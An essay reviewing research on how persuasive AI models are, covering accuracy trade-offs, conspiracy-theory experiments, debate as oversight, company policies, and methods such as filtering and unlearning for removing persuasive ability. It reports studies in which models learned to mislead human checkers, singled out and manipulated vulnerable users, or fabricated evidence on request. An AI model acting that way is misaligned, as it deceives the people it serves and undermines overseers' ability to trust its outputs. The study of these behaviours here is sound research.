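In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that more persuasive models tended to be less accurate, the opposite of what we would expect if false claims made models less persuasive. They used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims on a scale from 0 to 100, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. On a sample of messages, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate.

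The most persuasive of the eight prompts, which told models to present many facts, lowered the share of claims that were accurate. With this prompt the share was 62 per cent for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, compared with 78 per cent with the others. For GPT-4.5 it fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. Selecting replies with a reward model made the open models more persuasive and reduced their accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

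By a rough calculation, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than twice as many accurate claims per conversation with the information prompt as with the other prompts, and more than four times as many inaccurate ones. With the other prompts, it made about 9 claims per conversation, of which about 7 were accurate and 2 were not. With the information prompt, it made more than 25, of which about 16 were accurate and 10 were not.

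However, the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. Similarly, fine-tuning made the models' claims more accurate without detectably changing how persuasive the models were.

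The fabrication test is weaker than it seems, because an instruction that adds only 2.5 points of inaccuracy barely changes what people read. But all three results suggest that false claims arise mostly from asking a model for more facts than it can reliably supply. If so, a developer could remove many of them without making the model much less persuasive. The bricklayer would get more accurate information, and the model would be about as likely to talk him into supporting the bill.

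Greater general competence can help a model stay accurate when it is trying to persuade, but knowing more facts evidently doesn't ensure this. Among the open models with identical post-training, larger ones were more accurate. But in the second experiment, more than 30 per cent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate. That was about the same as for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released over two years earlier.

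### Conspiracy theories, for and against

Political positions such as a higher retirement age are rarely true or false in themselves, so the *Science* study can't directly measure whether models are more persuasive when they argue for true claims. Conspiracy theories are better suited to this. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, that conversations with GPT-4 lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about a fifth, and that the effect was still there two months later. The researchers didn't test whether GPT-4 could also increase belief in conspiracy theories, so the result doesn't show that true claims have an advantage.

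Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested both. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for the theory or against it. Because participants started out undecided, their belief could move equally far either way. An automated fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true, so arguing against them was nearly always arguing for the truth. The table shows how far belief moved in the direction the model argued for, on a scale of 0 to 100.

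| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | Truth asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate information | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 9.2 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | −2.4 |

Without a rule about accuracy, GPT-4o was about equally persuasive when arguing for and against conspiracy theories. The newer models differed from one another, but none of the three came close to failing at promoting conspiracy theories. People who talked with a GPT-4o that promoted a theory rated its arguments as stronger and more informative than did people who heard the arguments against. The researchers had no control group because earlier studies of this kind found almost no change after a chat about something else.

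True arguments produced large shifts in belief more often than false ones, a difference that averages don't show. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it. The false arguments tended to convince people that the theory might have some truth to it, while the true ones led a minority to largely abandon it.

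Truth had a larger advantage in what people were willing to say in public. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by less than 9 points, which could be chance, even though both models had raised private belief by more than 20 points. People may be more careful when their reputation is at stake. Their reluctance to post helps limit the spread of a falsehood, but does less for those who now partly believe it.

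### A rule to use only accurate information

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of its claims supporting conspiracy theories that were rated clearly false dropped from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent. Its persuasive effect in favour of the theories fell by almost two thirds, while its effect against them stayed about the same.

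Some of this asymmetry arose because the model didn't always argue for the theory it was supposed to promote. In 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was given that task, it made little effort and often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Belief in those conversations fell by an average of 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept about 64 per cent of its earlier effect. Among only the theories that the model would defend, the asymmetry was 3.1 points instead of 6.4. So roughly half of the asymmetry came from the model's failure to argue for some theories, and the rest from its weaker arguments for the others.

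This is the best support so far for the view that models can be made more convincing for true claims than for false ones. As this view predicts, the rule confining the model to accurate claims widened the gap in persuasiveness between true and false positions without making the model noticeably less convincing about the true ones. The rule also relies on general competence, because the model has to know which claims are accurate to follow it, so a more knowledgeable model should follow it better.

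A rule in the prompt doesn't protect against the person writing the prompt, who can leave it out. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without such a rule. When the researchers asked it to promote a conspiracy theory and explicitly allowed it to invent evidence, only 3.6 per cent of its claims were false. It argued against the theory in most conversations, and belief fell by 14 points. With the same permission, 41 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's claims were false, as were 82 per cent of Grok 4's and 89 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's. A developer can evidently build this tendency into a capable model. However, GPT-5.2 resisted mostly by refusing to argue for falsehoods, and the experiment doesn't show how persuasive it would be if someone got around that refusal.

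Famous conspiracy theories are also an easy case. The training text of any large model contains detailed rebuttals of the idea that the moon landings were faked. No such rebuttals exist for a false rumour about a pension bill published last week, so a model could mistake the rumour for the truth and repeat it without breaking the rule.

### Adding an opponent

Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, doesn't rely on the persuader's own honesty, because a second model tries to expose its errors.

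Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science fiction stories. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge couldn't read the story, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the text. For comparison, the judge could instead question a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent after talking with a single adviser, and 60 per cent with no help. For language model judges, the figures were 76, 54 and 48 per cent.

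The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and having another model pick the most convincing, much as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their reward model. To measure the result they used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}},$$

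so a lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent of the time. Each model got one rating for arguing for correct answers and another for incorrect ones, and the difference between them is a truth asymmetry in Elo points. It was positive, and it grew as the debaters became more persuasive. More persuasive debaters therefore led the judge to the right answer more often.

With a single adviser, the same kind of selection had the opposite effect. It helped advisers arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and can challenge false claims, so selection favours arguments that are hard to refute. A lone adviser only needs an argument whose flaws the judge won't notice. The advantage of true claims in these experiments therefore depended on the setting as much as on the model, and the single-adviser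 setting most resembles an ordinary chatbot.

Later results are more mixed. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with language models as judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser assigned a side at random. But compared with letting the judge answer unaided, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see. Results varied on mathematics and general reasoning, and stronger debaters raised accuracy by less than Khan and colleagues had found.

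In 2025, Rahman and colleagues tested debate on real disputes in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. People judging claims about COVID-19 and climate change were right more often after hearing two AI advisers on opposite sides than after hearing one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed deliberately tangled arguments in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, also from 2025. Their rules let an honest debater win with about as much computation as its opponent, but only if small errors in estimating the parts of an argument don't change the overall conclusion. Judges' prior opinions also remain a problem, as they were with Zaman and colleagues' AI jurors.

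Debate matters more because ordinary training for human approval can shrink the truth asymmetry that a developer is trying to widen. Developers commonly train models this way, and a person who approves answers after a quick look resembles a judge with a single adviser. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models for approval on reading questions and programming tasks, and gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer. The training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but it made their wrong answers more convincing, even though nobody had asked the models to deceive. The rate at which people approved incorrect answers rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks.

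A second model can still help after someone has been persuaded of a false claim. In the conspiracy experiments, after participants had talked with a model that promoted their theory, Costello and colleagues told them that the model had misled them, then had a second model correct its false claims. In the experiment with the standard GPT-4o, this lowered belief by 15.4 points, to slightly below where it had started. One participant suspected that the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. His confidence rose from 49 to 99 per cent after the first conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction. Outside an experiment, though, people would rarely get a correction minutes after being misled, or even know that they needed one.

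### Misleading facts and questions of value

Accuracy rules apply to individual claims, but a model can mislead with claims that are all true. Even under the accuracy rule, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. Costello and colleagues also found that in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the standard GPT-4o still raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as it did overall. It could emphasize suggestive facts, leave out context, or combine two true statements to imply a false one. Psychologists call this *paltering*.

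To stop this, a developer would have to judge whether the whole argument leaves the listener with a true belief. That is possible when the conclusion is plainly false. A model with the information that the bill wouldn't abolish the state pension can refuse to imply that it would, even if each sentence is accurate. It is harder when the conclusion is true but exaggerated, because somebody has to decide how worried a person should be about a risk of 2 in 100.

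Training can't reward a model for getting a forecast right until the outcome is known. For example, nobody will know for years whether a pension bill will save as much money as the government expects. Until then, the most a developer can ask is that the model state the uncertainty honestly.

Truth asymmetry isn't defined for questions of value. Suppose one campaign uses a model to argue that 68 is a fair retirement age because people are living longer, and another uses it to argue that 68 is unfair because manual workers tend to die younger. Both campaigns can stick to the truth, so a third model acting as an opponent would have no lie to expose. It could only present the other side's facts and leave the listener to weigh them. A truth rule would stop either campaign from inventing statistics, but the *Science* study suggests that they would lose little persuasive power without invented ones.

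## Refusing persuasive tasks and removing the ability to persuade

Rules about truth don't stop a model from campaigning on questions of value. To prevent that, a developer has to limit persuasion itself, by training the model to refuse persuasive tasks or by removing its ability to do them. The large AI companies already have their models refuse some of these tasks. Researchers have developed removal methods mainly for dangerous knowledge about biology and hacking, so it is much less certain how well those methods would work for persuasion.

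### What the companies prohibit

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November, forbid using its services to manipulate or deceive people, exploit their vulnerabilities or impersonate others. They also forbid political campaigning and lobbying. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, rules out "targeted or scaled" manipulation.

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bans campaigning, which it defines as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A politician may still get help with a speech that a person will deliver. But a campaign may not use the model to write texts to voters, adapt a message to different groups, decide which voter gets which message, or run a chatbot that talks with the public. The ban on adapting messages to different groups applies even if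 a person reviews each one. OpenAI's stated reason is that the public and governments need more time to adapt to AI.

These limits depend on scale and on who delivers the message, so the model can write the politician's speech as persuasively as it is able. Because a bill in parliament is not a candidate, a party or a ballot measure, a chatbot that argued with bricklayers about a pension bill might not even count as campaigning, though it might still count as lobbying.

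Anthropic used to ban nearly all campaign and lobbying content. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that the ban also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. The company replaced it with narrower bans on deceptive or disruptive uses and on voter targeting. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, a revision effective from 12 November 2026 also drops the blanket ban on personalized targeting but still forbids deceptive targeting.

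Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* forbids fake personas, impersonation, hidden sponsorship and misleading information about elections. It also forbids products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" to impair people's decisions. An honest campaign can apparently use Claude to tailor messages to voters, which OpenAI doesn't allow for its own models.

Anthropic also has a separate document, its constitution, on how Claude itself should behave. The constitution distinguishes Claude's own statements from text that it writes on request. Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and should be wary of promoting its own views. But it may write a persuasive essay if a user asks for one, because both know that the essay doesn't express Claude's opinion. Later readers may not know this. Whether Claude should help in such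 cases depends on the harm the essay could do, which the constitution treats separately from Claude's honesty.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, as revised in December 2024, forbids fraud, impersonation intended to deceive, and misleading claims about democratic processes. It has no general ban on campaigning.

None of these rules requires a model to be bad at persuasion. A usage policy binds customers rather than the model, so it affects which requests are refused only if the company trains the model to follow it or blocks requests with separate filters.

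### How well refusals work

*SpecEval* (2025) compared the behaviour of 16 models with their developers' published rules. In the main comparison, a model from the same company judged each one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84 per cent of the time on average. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 79 per cent of the time, but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. The true figures could be lower, because a judge from the same company might misread a rule in the same way as the model it judges.

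Anthropic reports that its newer models do well on its own tests of election misuse. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful requests, such as writing election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as writing campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 handled all of them appropriately, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled all but about one. In longer simulated conversations, where a user worked step by step towards an influence operation, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 per cent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90 per cent.

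Real operations can be harder to recognize from a single request. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including influence operations and scams. *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*, in Search Engine Journal, describes one of these cases, in which about 70 websites posed as independent local news outlets but were all linked to a French advertising agency. The operators used Claude to write articles. The network published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, and most of the articles got little attention from readers. Writing an article for a local news site is an ordinary task, and Claude may have had no way of seeing the network of sites that made the work deceptive. Anthropic stopped the operation by banning the organization.

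Kowal and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of topics in *It's the Thought that Counts*. Their test has 600 claims in six categories, from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories and support for acts such as kidnapping. They told each model to persuade a simulated user who doubted the claim, and another model judged whether the replies were attempts to persuade.

Both open-weight and closed models frequently tried to persuade on harmful topics. Dementaviciute and colleagues summarize the findings as showing that models often argued for things they would refuse to help with directly. This suggests that refusal training taught the models to withhold instructions for harmful acts more reliably than arguments for them. FAR.AI later retested newer models on the most extreme topics and found that GPT and Claude models had improved but Gemini had got worse.

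A model that refuses to persuade people on extreme topics may still do so on others. In Costello and colleagues' 2026 experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 argued effectively for conspiracy theories when told to. A developer would have to decide separately whether a model should refuse to promote terrorism, a conspiracy theory or a higher retirement age, and most people would probably disagree with a refusal in at least one of those cases.

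### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Refusing requests based on their topic or wording won't stop a model from answering a neutral question about a pension bill with a one-sided case for it.

A model might acquire such a habit from training for another purpose. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, give the example of a developer who trains a model to show users shopping opportunities and unintentionally makes it more inclined to persuade them about other things. To test for unprompted persuasion, they used Kowal and colleagues' claims without the instruction to persuade. They ran all their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

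They first tried *steering*, which alters a model's activations while it is running and leaves its parameters alone. Researchers find the average difference between the activations when a model shows some trait and when it doesn't. This gives a direction $v$, and they add a multiple of it to the activations $h$ at one or more layers:

$$h' = h + s\,v,$$

where $s$ sets the strength. Chang and colleagues used directions for evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). They made a fourth direction from 36 pairs of replies, one of which attempted persuasion while the other did not.

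Steering had small and uneven effects. Steering single layers slightly reduced persuasion attempts on most subjects, although the hallucination direction raised them from 24 to 28 per cent on conspiracy theories. Steering all layers slightly increased attempts on harmless facts and conspiracy theories, and slightly reduced them on harmless opinions and on claims about loosening human control of AI. The direction made specifically from persuasion attempts worked no better than the others.

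Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. The researchers took arguments about uncontroversial subjects from Anthropic's 2024 persuasion data, removed 280 that used false claims, and fine-tuned the model on the roughly 1,000 truthful arguments that remained. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on harmful replies written in an evil persona. The table shows how often each version tried, unprompted, to persuade the user of a harmful claim.

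| Subject of the claim | Original model | After harmless persuasive text | After evil replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Loosening human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% | 82% |

Fine-tuning on the harmless text also raised the rate of persuasion attempts on harmless opinions from 59 to 72 per cent, while the rate on controversial subjects barely changed (78 to 77 per cent). In one example, the fine-tuned model told a user who condemned kidnapping and torture that such measures might sometimes be necessary to protect others.

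For conspiracy theories, a small amount of truthful text produced a large change. The other two results rest on few conversations. If the six categories are of equal size, 4 per cent is four conversations out of 100. Chang and colleagues tested one model with one persuasion dataset, and no people checked the judge's decisions. The judge may also have counted fairly mild advocacy as persuasion. It found persuasion in 78 per cent of the original model's replies on controversial subjects, though the researchers describe that model's replies as typically balanced. The experiment is evidence about the model's willingness to persuade rather than its ability, because nobody measured whether the fine-tuned model was more convincing.

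Companies often fine-tune a general model for their own products. A model that passed every refusal test could start pushing opinions after a retailer trains it to sell. The retailer would find out only by testing what the model does when no one has asked it to persuade.

### The ability behind a refusal

A model that almost always refuses a task can still have much of the ability to do it. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, Anthropic tested whether models could plan and run an influence operation with no human prompting along the way. With safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half, although Anthropic says they would still need substantial human direction. The test measured whether models could organize a campaign, not how many people the campaign would convince.

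People can train refusals out of an open model. This is less of a problem for a company that lets users reach its model only through its own service. A developer who wants to publish a model's parameters therefore has a stronger reason to look for ways to remove an ability altogether.

### Filtering the training text

The simplest approach is to keep the unwanted material out of the training data. Before pre-training, software searches the text for suspicious terms, a classifier checks the matching documents, and the developer removes those the classifier flags.

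In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered text and found no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted relearning through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. This was more than ten times as much training as models protected by earlier methods, applied after pre-training, could withstand. But the filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt.

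Filtering training data can have a narrower effect. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reduced a model's above-chance accuracy on questions about them by a third and left its other abilities intact.

More precise filters may keep more of the useful material. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. This weakened medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to other subjects. Their largest filtered models would have needed about 7,000 times as much computing power to match unfiltered models in medicine.

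### Unlearning

Filtering is no help once a model exists, because the developer would have to train a new one. Unlearning changes the existing model instead. One well-known method comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a study that also introduced a widely used test of hazardous knowledge. It scrambles the model's activations on text it should forget and preserves them on other text, by making this sum as small as possible:

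$$\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x_f) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x_r) - h_{\text{old}}(x_r)\rVert^2$$

$x_f$ is text to forget, $x_r$ is text to retain, and $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are the activations at a chosen layer before and after the change. The vector $u$ points in a fixed random direction, and $c$ sets its length. The first term turns the activations on hazardous text into something close to noise. The second term penalizes changes to the activations on ordinary text, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that penalty.

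With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on four-option questions about hazardous biology fell from 64 to 31 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58 to 57 per cent. The losses were larger in MMLU's virology and computer security sections, the subjects closest to the knowledge the researchers wanted to remove.

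Łucki, Wei and colleagues reported later in 2024 that training the altered model on just ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous knowledge, so most of it had been hidden rather than removed.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues made unlearning harder to reverse. They train a model to unlearn the material, then partly randomize a copy of it and train the copy to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The copy learns the behaviour in those outputs, but not the knowledge that remains in the unlearned model without appearing in them. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the copy resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power.

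### Confining an ability to removable parts

A developer can also decide before training where the model will store unwanted knowledge. The developer sets aside some of the network's parameters, and only those change when the model trains on text labelled as unwanted. After training, the developer sets them to zero, which should remove the knowledge stored there.

This method has an advantage over filtering when the labels contain mistakes. If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it as it would from any other. But once the reserved parameters start to specialize in a subject, they also tend to absorb what the model learns from unlabelled text about that subject.

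*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this method on biology, using a small model trained on English Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, the method removed knowledge of biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did. Relearning biology also took seven times as many training steps as it did after the unlearning method from *The WMDP Benchmark*. It is unknown whether this holds for models hundreds or thousands of times larger.

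### Training against a persuasion score

The first three methods need examples of what to remove. A developer could instead penalize the result, using a reward model for persuasion. To keep a useless model from scoring well, the reward would have to include understanding too. A simple version is

$$R = U - \lambda\,\lvert P\rvert,$$

where $U$ is the reader's quiz score, $P$ is the shift in opinion, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The bars around $P$ make a shift in either direction count against the model. Without them, it could earn a higher reward by talking the bricklayer out of the bill.

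Suppose a model has written three hypothetical explanations of the pension bill:

| Explanation | Quiz score | Shift | Reward if λ = 1 | Reward if λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full account, mostly about the savings | 80 | 4 | 76 | 0 |
| Full account, with both sides in turn | 78 | 1 | 77 | 58 |
| Vague summary | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

With a small penalty, training favours the balanced account, but with a large one it favours the vague summary.

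Even a well-chosen penalty changes only how the model behaves on tasks like those in training. A model trained on explaining the bill may learn to explain it more neutrally and still campaign well when told to. The developer could also reward the model for failing at campaigning, but it might then learn to hold back, which would again change its willingness to persuade rather than its ability.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate them. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving normally with everyone else. Extra safety training, or using another model to filter out bad replies, reduced manipulation in some settings but backfired in others,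 sometimes making the manipulation subtler. A persuasion score could fail in the same way if the model finds methods of influence that the reward model doesn't detect.

### Whether persuasion has anything to forget

None of these removal experiments on biology, medicine and hacking tried to remove persuasion, so whether the methods could do so has to be judged from what they require. Most of the methods depend on a boundary between what the model should forget and what it should keep. In biology, a specialist can tell whether a document explains how to make a virus spread more easily, and an exam can test whether the model still knows how.

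Persuasive text has no such boundary. It includes advertisements and election leaflets, but also court judgments, job applications, restaurant reviews and scientific papers that defend a hypothesis. Filtering out everything written in support of a conclusion would remove much of the text from which a model can learn to reason. Filtering token by token wouldn't help much either, because honest and misleading accounts can use the same true sentences.

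Persuasion material removed from the training data would also be easier to replace than hazardous biology material. A model that wasn't trained on a dangerous laboratory procedure can't easily work it out, but a model that can describe the pension bill accurately and write clearly has most of what it needs to argue for the bill. The filtered biology models could use hazardous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. For persuasion, the prompt could be as short as an instruction to present many facts, which a model can follow without having been trained on sales manuals.

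Some parts of persuasion can be separated from general competence. A developer could filter scam scripts, guides to emotional manipulation and advice on matching messages to personality types out of the training data, or make the model unlearn them. This would probably do little damage to the model's ability to explain things, and it might make some kinds of fraud harder. But the model would probably still change political opinions nearly as well, because it could still use facts to argue.

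Confining persuasion to removable parameters might cope best with the inevitable labelling mistakes. But those parameters might also absorb skills that persuasive writing shares with other argument, such as anticipating objections, and the model would lose those skills when the developer deleted the parameters. Chang and colleagues' steering results are also a weak reason for doubt. If a single direction in the network controlled persuasion, adding it should have produced many more attempts to persuade than they found. However, they tested only a 7-billion-parameter model and measured only whether it tried to persuade.

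Even a successful removal might not last, because anyone who wanted to restore the ability could easily find the training material. O'Brien and colleagues needed a large collection of specialist text to teach the filtered biology models what they had missed, but persuasive writing is in every newspaper archive. Chang and colleagues' model became much readier to argue for conspiracy theories after training on about 1,000 harmless arguments. That model had never lost its ability to persuade, so the experiment can't show how quickly a lost ability would return.

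## What weakening persuasion would do to explanation and honest argument

Removing persuasion from a model's parameters would probably also damage skills the model needs for explanation, such as anticipating objections. A developer could instead limit how the model talks to people, for example by shortening its replies, withholding user data or requiring counterarguments. Every such limit takes away something useful for explanation or honest argument, but some do much more harm than others.

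### Shorter replies and fewer claims

The closest thing to a direct test is a 2026 experiment in which Hackenburg and colleagues held models to the length and speed of human debaters. The limit reduced persuasion by 4.2 percentage points, or about 30 per cent. On scales from 0 to 100, participants' ratings of the model's arguments and of how much they had learned also fell, each by about 11.8 points. Their ratings of how understood they felt fell by 6.8 points and of enjoyment by 6.4, but they rated the models 7.5 points more human.

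The limit therefore seems to have reduced information more than rapport. A 55-word reply can tell the bricklayer that the pension bill would make him wait two more years, but may not have room for the rules on ill health. Honest argument could suffer more than one-sided argument, because caveats take up words without helping the case.

A milder limit did no detectable harm in a study of honest argument. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had GPT-4 argue against conspiracy theories with 1,290 Americans who believed them, and changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

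| Instruction to GPT-4 | Average fall in belief (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Argue with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| Keep replies as short as possible while still being persuasive | 13.8 |
| Inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Asking GPT-4 for short replies cut the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 and the number of claims from 26 to 18. GPT-4 mostly dropped the friendly remarks and kept the rebuttals. Removing the facts, by contrast, reduced the effect by almost two thirds.

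These results don't contradict the British ones. At the rate seen in the British results, making a third fewer claims would reduce the effect by about 1.5 points, and the American experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points. It also measured belief, so it can't show whether people who got short replies understood less.

### Feeling informed and being informed

The 11.8-point fall in felt learning doesn't measure the cost to explanation, because feeling informed was associated with false claims as much as with true ones. Persuaded people may also rate everything about a conversation more highly, which Hackenburg and colleagues suggest as an explanation for Claude's high ratings in their donation experiment. A less persuasive model could therefore get lower ratings for teaching even if people learned as much from it.

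How much people feel they have learned also varies with how often they use chatbots. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) studied a chatbot that advises voters. Compared with people who rarely or never used chatbots, daily users had 2.4 times the odds of reporting a larger gain in knowledge. Practice may have helped them learn more, or they may just have liked chatbots.

*Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) measured both knowledge and confidence in 152 participants in the United States and India, who held 397 conversations with a tutoring chatbot about issues such as crime and unemployment. People's confidence rose more when more of the tutor's text was explanation, and part of this increase didn't depend on how they responded to it. Their knowledge scores improved only to the extent that they engaged with the material, as measured by signs of reasoning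 and doubt in what they wrote. These findings are correlations, because the researchers didn't vary the explanations at random. But they suggest that a shorter reply could leave people feeling less sure without teaching them less, especially if it prompts them to ask questions.

Knowledge and confidence can even move in opposite directions. *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, randomly gave California voters either a chatbot or a traditional digital guide to the November 2024 ballot measures. Compared with the guide, the chatbot helped voters answer in-depth questions and made them less overconfident.

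Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, came closer to testing knowledge and persuasion together. They asked British participants how far they agreed with true statements, false statements and political opinions before and after researching topics such as immigration. Telling GPT-4o to be persuasive didn't change how much people learned, but it didn't move their opinions more than the ordinary version did either. The result therefore can't show that people learn as much when a model's persuasiveness changes. Because the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

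They also found that researching a topic changed people's political opinions on average, by the same amount whether people used a chatbot or a search engine. Facts change opinions even when nobody is campaigning, so a developer who tried to stop a chatbot from changing opinions at all might have to stop people from learning.

People can also change their minds without gaining a skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that conversations with AI made people believe false claims less but didn't make them better at judging claims later.

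### Neutral tone and less warmth

In the conspiracy experiment, telling GPT-4 to inform people instead of persuading them removed much of its rapport-building, but left its evidence almost unchanged and did not detectably reduce its persuasive effect. That is good news for honest argument, but it means that a neutral tone does little to limit persuasion when the facts mostly favour one side. The same instruction might reduce persuasion more on the pension bill, because a model that stopped campaigning would probably choose its facts more evenly.

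A developer can also train a model to be less warm. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) first made five models warmer by fine-tuning them on thousands of chatbot replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. The warm models had error rates 7.4 percentage points higher on average across tests of medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and disinformation. The gap grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief, because the warm models tended to agree with it. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model did worse on general knowledge.

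They then trained two of the models to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the model and test condition, the error rate changed by between +3 and -13 percentage points. Reducing warmth seems to do little harm to accuracy, and it may help by making a model less likely to flatter users who are wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test persuasion or teaching. If persuasion depends mostly on facts, a cold model may campaign nearly as well as a warm one, but a discouraged pupil may give up on it sooner.

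### Counterarguments and a declared aim

Requiring the model to give the other side's best arguments would improve most explanations of the pension bill, but it could also make the model more persuasive if it rebuts them. In a 1999 review of earlier experiments, Daniel O'Keefe found that messages that mention opposing arguments tend to persuade more than one-sided messages if they rebut those arguments, and less if they don't.

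If the rule also forbids rebuttals, it damages honest argument. Someone who asks whether vaccines cause autism should hear why people have thought so and why the evidence is against it. Giving both views equal space would leave a false impression of the evidence.

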